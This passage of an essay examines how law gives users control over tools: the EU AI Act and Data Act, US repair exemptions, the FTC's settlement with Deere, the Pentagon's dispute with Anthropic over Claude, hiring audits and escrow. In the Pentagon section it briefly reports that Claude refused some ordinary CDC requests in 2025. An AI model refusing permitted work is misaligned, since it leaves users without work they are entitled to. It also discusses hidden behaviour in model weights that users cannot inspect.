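None of the three articles gives Herbert's company a right to see the code, run its own tests on the supplier's servers or retrain the program. Retraining could also be expensive. Under Article 25, covered in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider and takes on all the supplier's duties. It is fair that whoever changes a system should answer for the change, but a small firm might leave a biased program alone to avoid these duties.

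These requirements don't apply yet. Those for hiring software were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring and education
- 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices

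Older systems can stay exempt for longer. For example, a supplier that sells the first copy of a hiring program before December 2027 can keep selling identical copies without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares firms from rebuilding products that already work, but it also gives them a reason to put off redesigning poor ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

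Many users get nothing from these articles. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the deployer rules don't cover purely personal use, so they don't help the driver with her navigation app. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes. Tractors and aircraft come under separate product laws, and the 2026 regulation moved other machinery out of the Act's main requirements too. The Commission must write equivalent rules for machinery, to apply by August 2028.

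### Data, and the freedom to leave

The EU's Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, covers connected products, or products that collect data and can transmit it, such as cars, tractors and smart fridges. Under the version adopted in 2023, a European farmer can get free access to the data her tractor generates and can have the maker send it to an independent mechanic.

Under the Data Act, a farmer is entitled to the soil moisture data her tractor collects, but not to the sowing recommendations the maker's algorithm derives from it. The maker can insist on confidentiality to protect trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to share the data. Most small manufacturers are exempt. Nothing in the Act lets her alter the tractor's software.

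The Data Act also helps business customers leave a cloud service. A provider can't require more than two months' notice, must help transfer the customer's data, and from 12 January 2027 can't charge for the switch. But the provider doesn't have to hand over its own intellectual property. So a firm that has spent two years correcting a supplier's AI model could take its documents, but would probably have to leave the improved model behind.

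In *The ethics of extension*, Stronge (2026) cites David Chalmers's view that if a phone is part of its owner's mind, stealing it is more like assault than theft. Stronge adds that companies own and control much of what a phone does, so a person on a two-year phone contract is renting part of her mind. He wants public or cooperative ownership of such tools, and AI systems that people can run on their own devices.

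A user who ran an AI system on her own computer would have most of the four powers directly, if she had the skill to use them. Public ownership is less certain to help, since a government could also change a tool without asking its users. Someone who loses ten years of notes when she changes supplier is badly off even if the notes were never part of her mind, so the case for being able to leave doesn't depend on the extended mind thesis.

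### Digital locks, repair and testing

In the United States, copyright law can stop people from opening products they own. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) prohibits breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work, such as a tractor's software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, and the current set runs until October 2027. One lets people break the locks on vehicles, including tractors, to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify them. Another covers good-faith security research.

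These exemptions permit breaking a lock, but the law still prohibits selling tools designed for that purpose. So a farmer is allowed to get past the lock on her tractor, but she may have to work out how by herself. The exemptions also don't require the maker to give her manuals, codes or software.

In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because the obstacles the researchers described came from AI companies' control of user accounts rather than from the law on digital locks. A company can close a researcher's account if her tests break its terms of use, and a copyright exemption would not restore the account.

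Some tests don't require opening the tool. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to diesel cars and measured their exhaust on the road. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company later admitted that its software reduced emissions only when it detected an official test. The researchers found the excess without the code, but access to it would have revealed the cause much sooner.

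EU repair law concentrates on household goods. A 2024 directive, which member states had to apply by 31 July 2026, requires makers of listed products such as washing machines and phones to repair them at a reasonable price. Makers can't use software or contracts to obstruct repair without a legitimate reason. But only consumers can demand a repair, and tractors aren't on the list.

### Farmers and John Deere

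The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states have used competition law to get farmers more than a copyright exemption could. In January 2025 they sued Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors. According to the FTC, only Deere's own software could perform every electronic repair on its machines, and Deere gave the full version only to authorised dealers. The complaint alleged that this caused delays and raised farmers' costs.

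Deere called the lawsuit baseless. It denied that its way of distributing tools was anticompetitive, as Raza reported in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (2026), and argued that it couldn't monopolise repair services because it doesn't provide them directly.

The two sides announced a settlement on 8 July 2026. For ten years, Deere has to offer farmers and independent mechanics repair resources equivalent to those of its dealers. They will be able to:

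- read and clear fault codes
- reprogram electronic parts and pair new ones with the machine
- restart a machine after an emissions fault has shut it down
- search the technical manuals and known solutions

The National Agricultural Law Center noted that the order needed a judge's approval to take effect. Deere had also agreed in April to pay $99 million to settle a separate lawsuit by farmers.

Repair campaigners welcomed the FTC's settlement with Deere. The technology news site 404 Media pointed out that earlier repair agreements had few or no means of enforcement, whereas Deere now has to report on its compliance. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson (2026) supported the settlement but had opposed filing the lawsuit, which he thought had disrupted negotiations that could have helped farmers sooner. Because the earlier agreements were weak, it is doubtful that negotiations alone would have done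 so, though nobody can know what Deere would have accepted without a lawsuit.

The settlement still leaves farmers at some disadvantage. Deere can charge for the tools on "fair and reasonable" terms, so the price may suit a busy workshop better than a farmer with one tractor. The company doesn't have to share a new tool until more than half of its US dealers have it. The FTC's list mainly covers restoring a machine to Deere's design. A farmer who wanted to change how the software controls her sprayer would get no source code.

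### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over its model Claude was about contract terms rather than digital locks. The Pentagon had used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025. The terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

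According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally declared on 3 March 2026 that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The government's supporters argue that decisions about war belong to officials who are accountable to the public. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute adds that the military faces a risk if a supplier can withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, even if the supplier never intends sabotage. At a hearing, two of the three appeals judges seemed sympathetic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Neomi Rao, calling the model "a fundamental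 black box".

Anthropic replied that it couldn't interfere because it has no access to Claude once the department has deployed it, according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026). The company said its two limits came from knowing how its models fail, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court found it undisputed that the company had no such access. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The court concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to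 respond. It added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way in a parallel case under a different law. It held, by two votes to one, that the department had "ample support" for considering Claude a national security risk. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the majority thought balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

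In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It objected that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon. Morse thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

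A supplier can influence a deployed model without having access to it, because the supplier trained it and will train the next version. The California order describes a small example from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Nothing in the record suggested malice, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But a refusal at the wrong moment could put a military user in serious trouble, whatever the reason for it.

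The government's concern is real for any customer that depends on a model it can't inspect, but it also applies to other suppliers of such models. By replacing Anthropic, the department can escape two contractual limits, but it may not be able to inspect the new supplier's model any better. To justify singling out Anthropic, the government needed a reason to distrust that company in particular, and the California court found that the government's stated reason was largely Anthropic's public criticism.

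The dispute also complicates the case for giving users more control. The farmer's repairs mostly affect her own harvest, but mass surveillance affects people who have no say in the contract. Anthropic's supporters can say that its limits protected those people, and the government can answer that elected officials should decide how to protect them.

### Makers' reasons for keeping tools closed

Manufacturers usually defend closed products by citing safety, liability, trade secrets and security. In a 2021 report to Congress, *Nixing the Fix*, the FTC found "scant evidence" for such arguments as reasons to restrict repair. The arguments are stronger as reasons to restrict modification.

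Rewriting a tractor's braking software can disable its brakes, which reading a fault code can't do. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency opposed letting owners break the locks on vehicle software, because some would use the access to make their engines more powerful and pollute more as a result. Two months later it accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. The agency's concern about owners was reasonable, but the locks had also helped to hide Volkswagen's cheating.

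A maker may also fear liability for a change it never approved. The law can move that responsibility to whoever made the change. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. This weakens the maker's argument, although a maker might still have to prove in court that the modification caused an accident.

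The case for trade secrets depends on what the user wants to see. A list of fault codes reveals little to competitors, whereas the weights of an AI model could reveal most of what the company has to sell. Secrecy can also hinder attackers for a while, but it keeps out honest researchers who might have found a flaw first. The maker can reduce the risk of their findings helping attackers by asking them to wait for a fix before they publish.

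### Auditors and escrow

A maker can let an independent auditor examine a system in confidence and publish only the conclusions. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires something similar for hiring software. An employer can't use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

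The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

In the invented hiring figures for April's case, 30% of women and 30% of men passed, so both had a ratio of 1. But the city's rules also require auditors to compare combinations of sex and race. 20% of Black women passed, compared with 40% in the most successful groups, which gives Black women a ratio of 0.5 and exposes the bias.

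The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.5 and keep using the tool unless another discrimination law prevented it. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell which. An audit can also go out of date when the supplier updates the program.

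Escrow protects customers if they lose a supplier. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Until then, the supplier keeps the code secret. A hospital might use escrow for the program that schedules its operating theatres.

For an AI system, the deposit would also need to include the model's weights and the software that runs them. This could have addressed part of the Pentagon's concern, because Anthropic couldn't have withheld a model the department relied on. Escrow wouldn't have revealed hidden behaviour in the weights, and the contract could still have limited what the department did with them.

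A deposit may also be useless when the hospital needs it, because the code is three versions old or nobody there can make it run. The hospital can guard against this by paying the escrow company to rebuild the working program from the deposit once a year, while the supplier is still available to answer questions.
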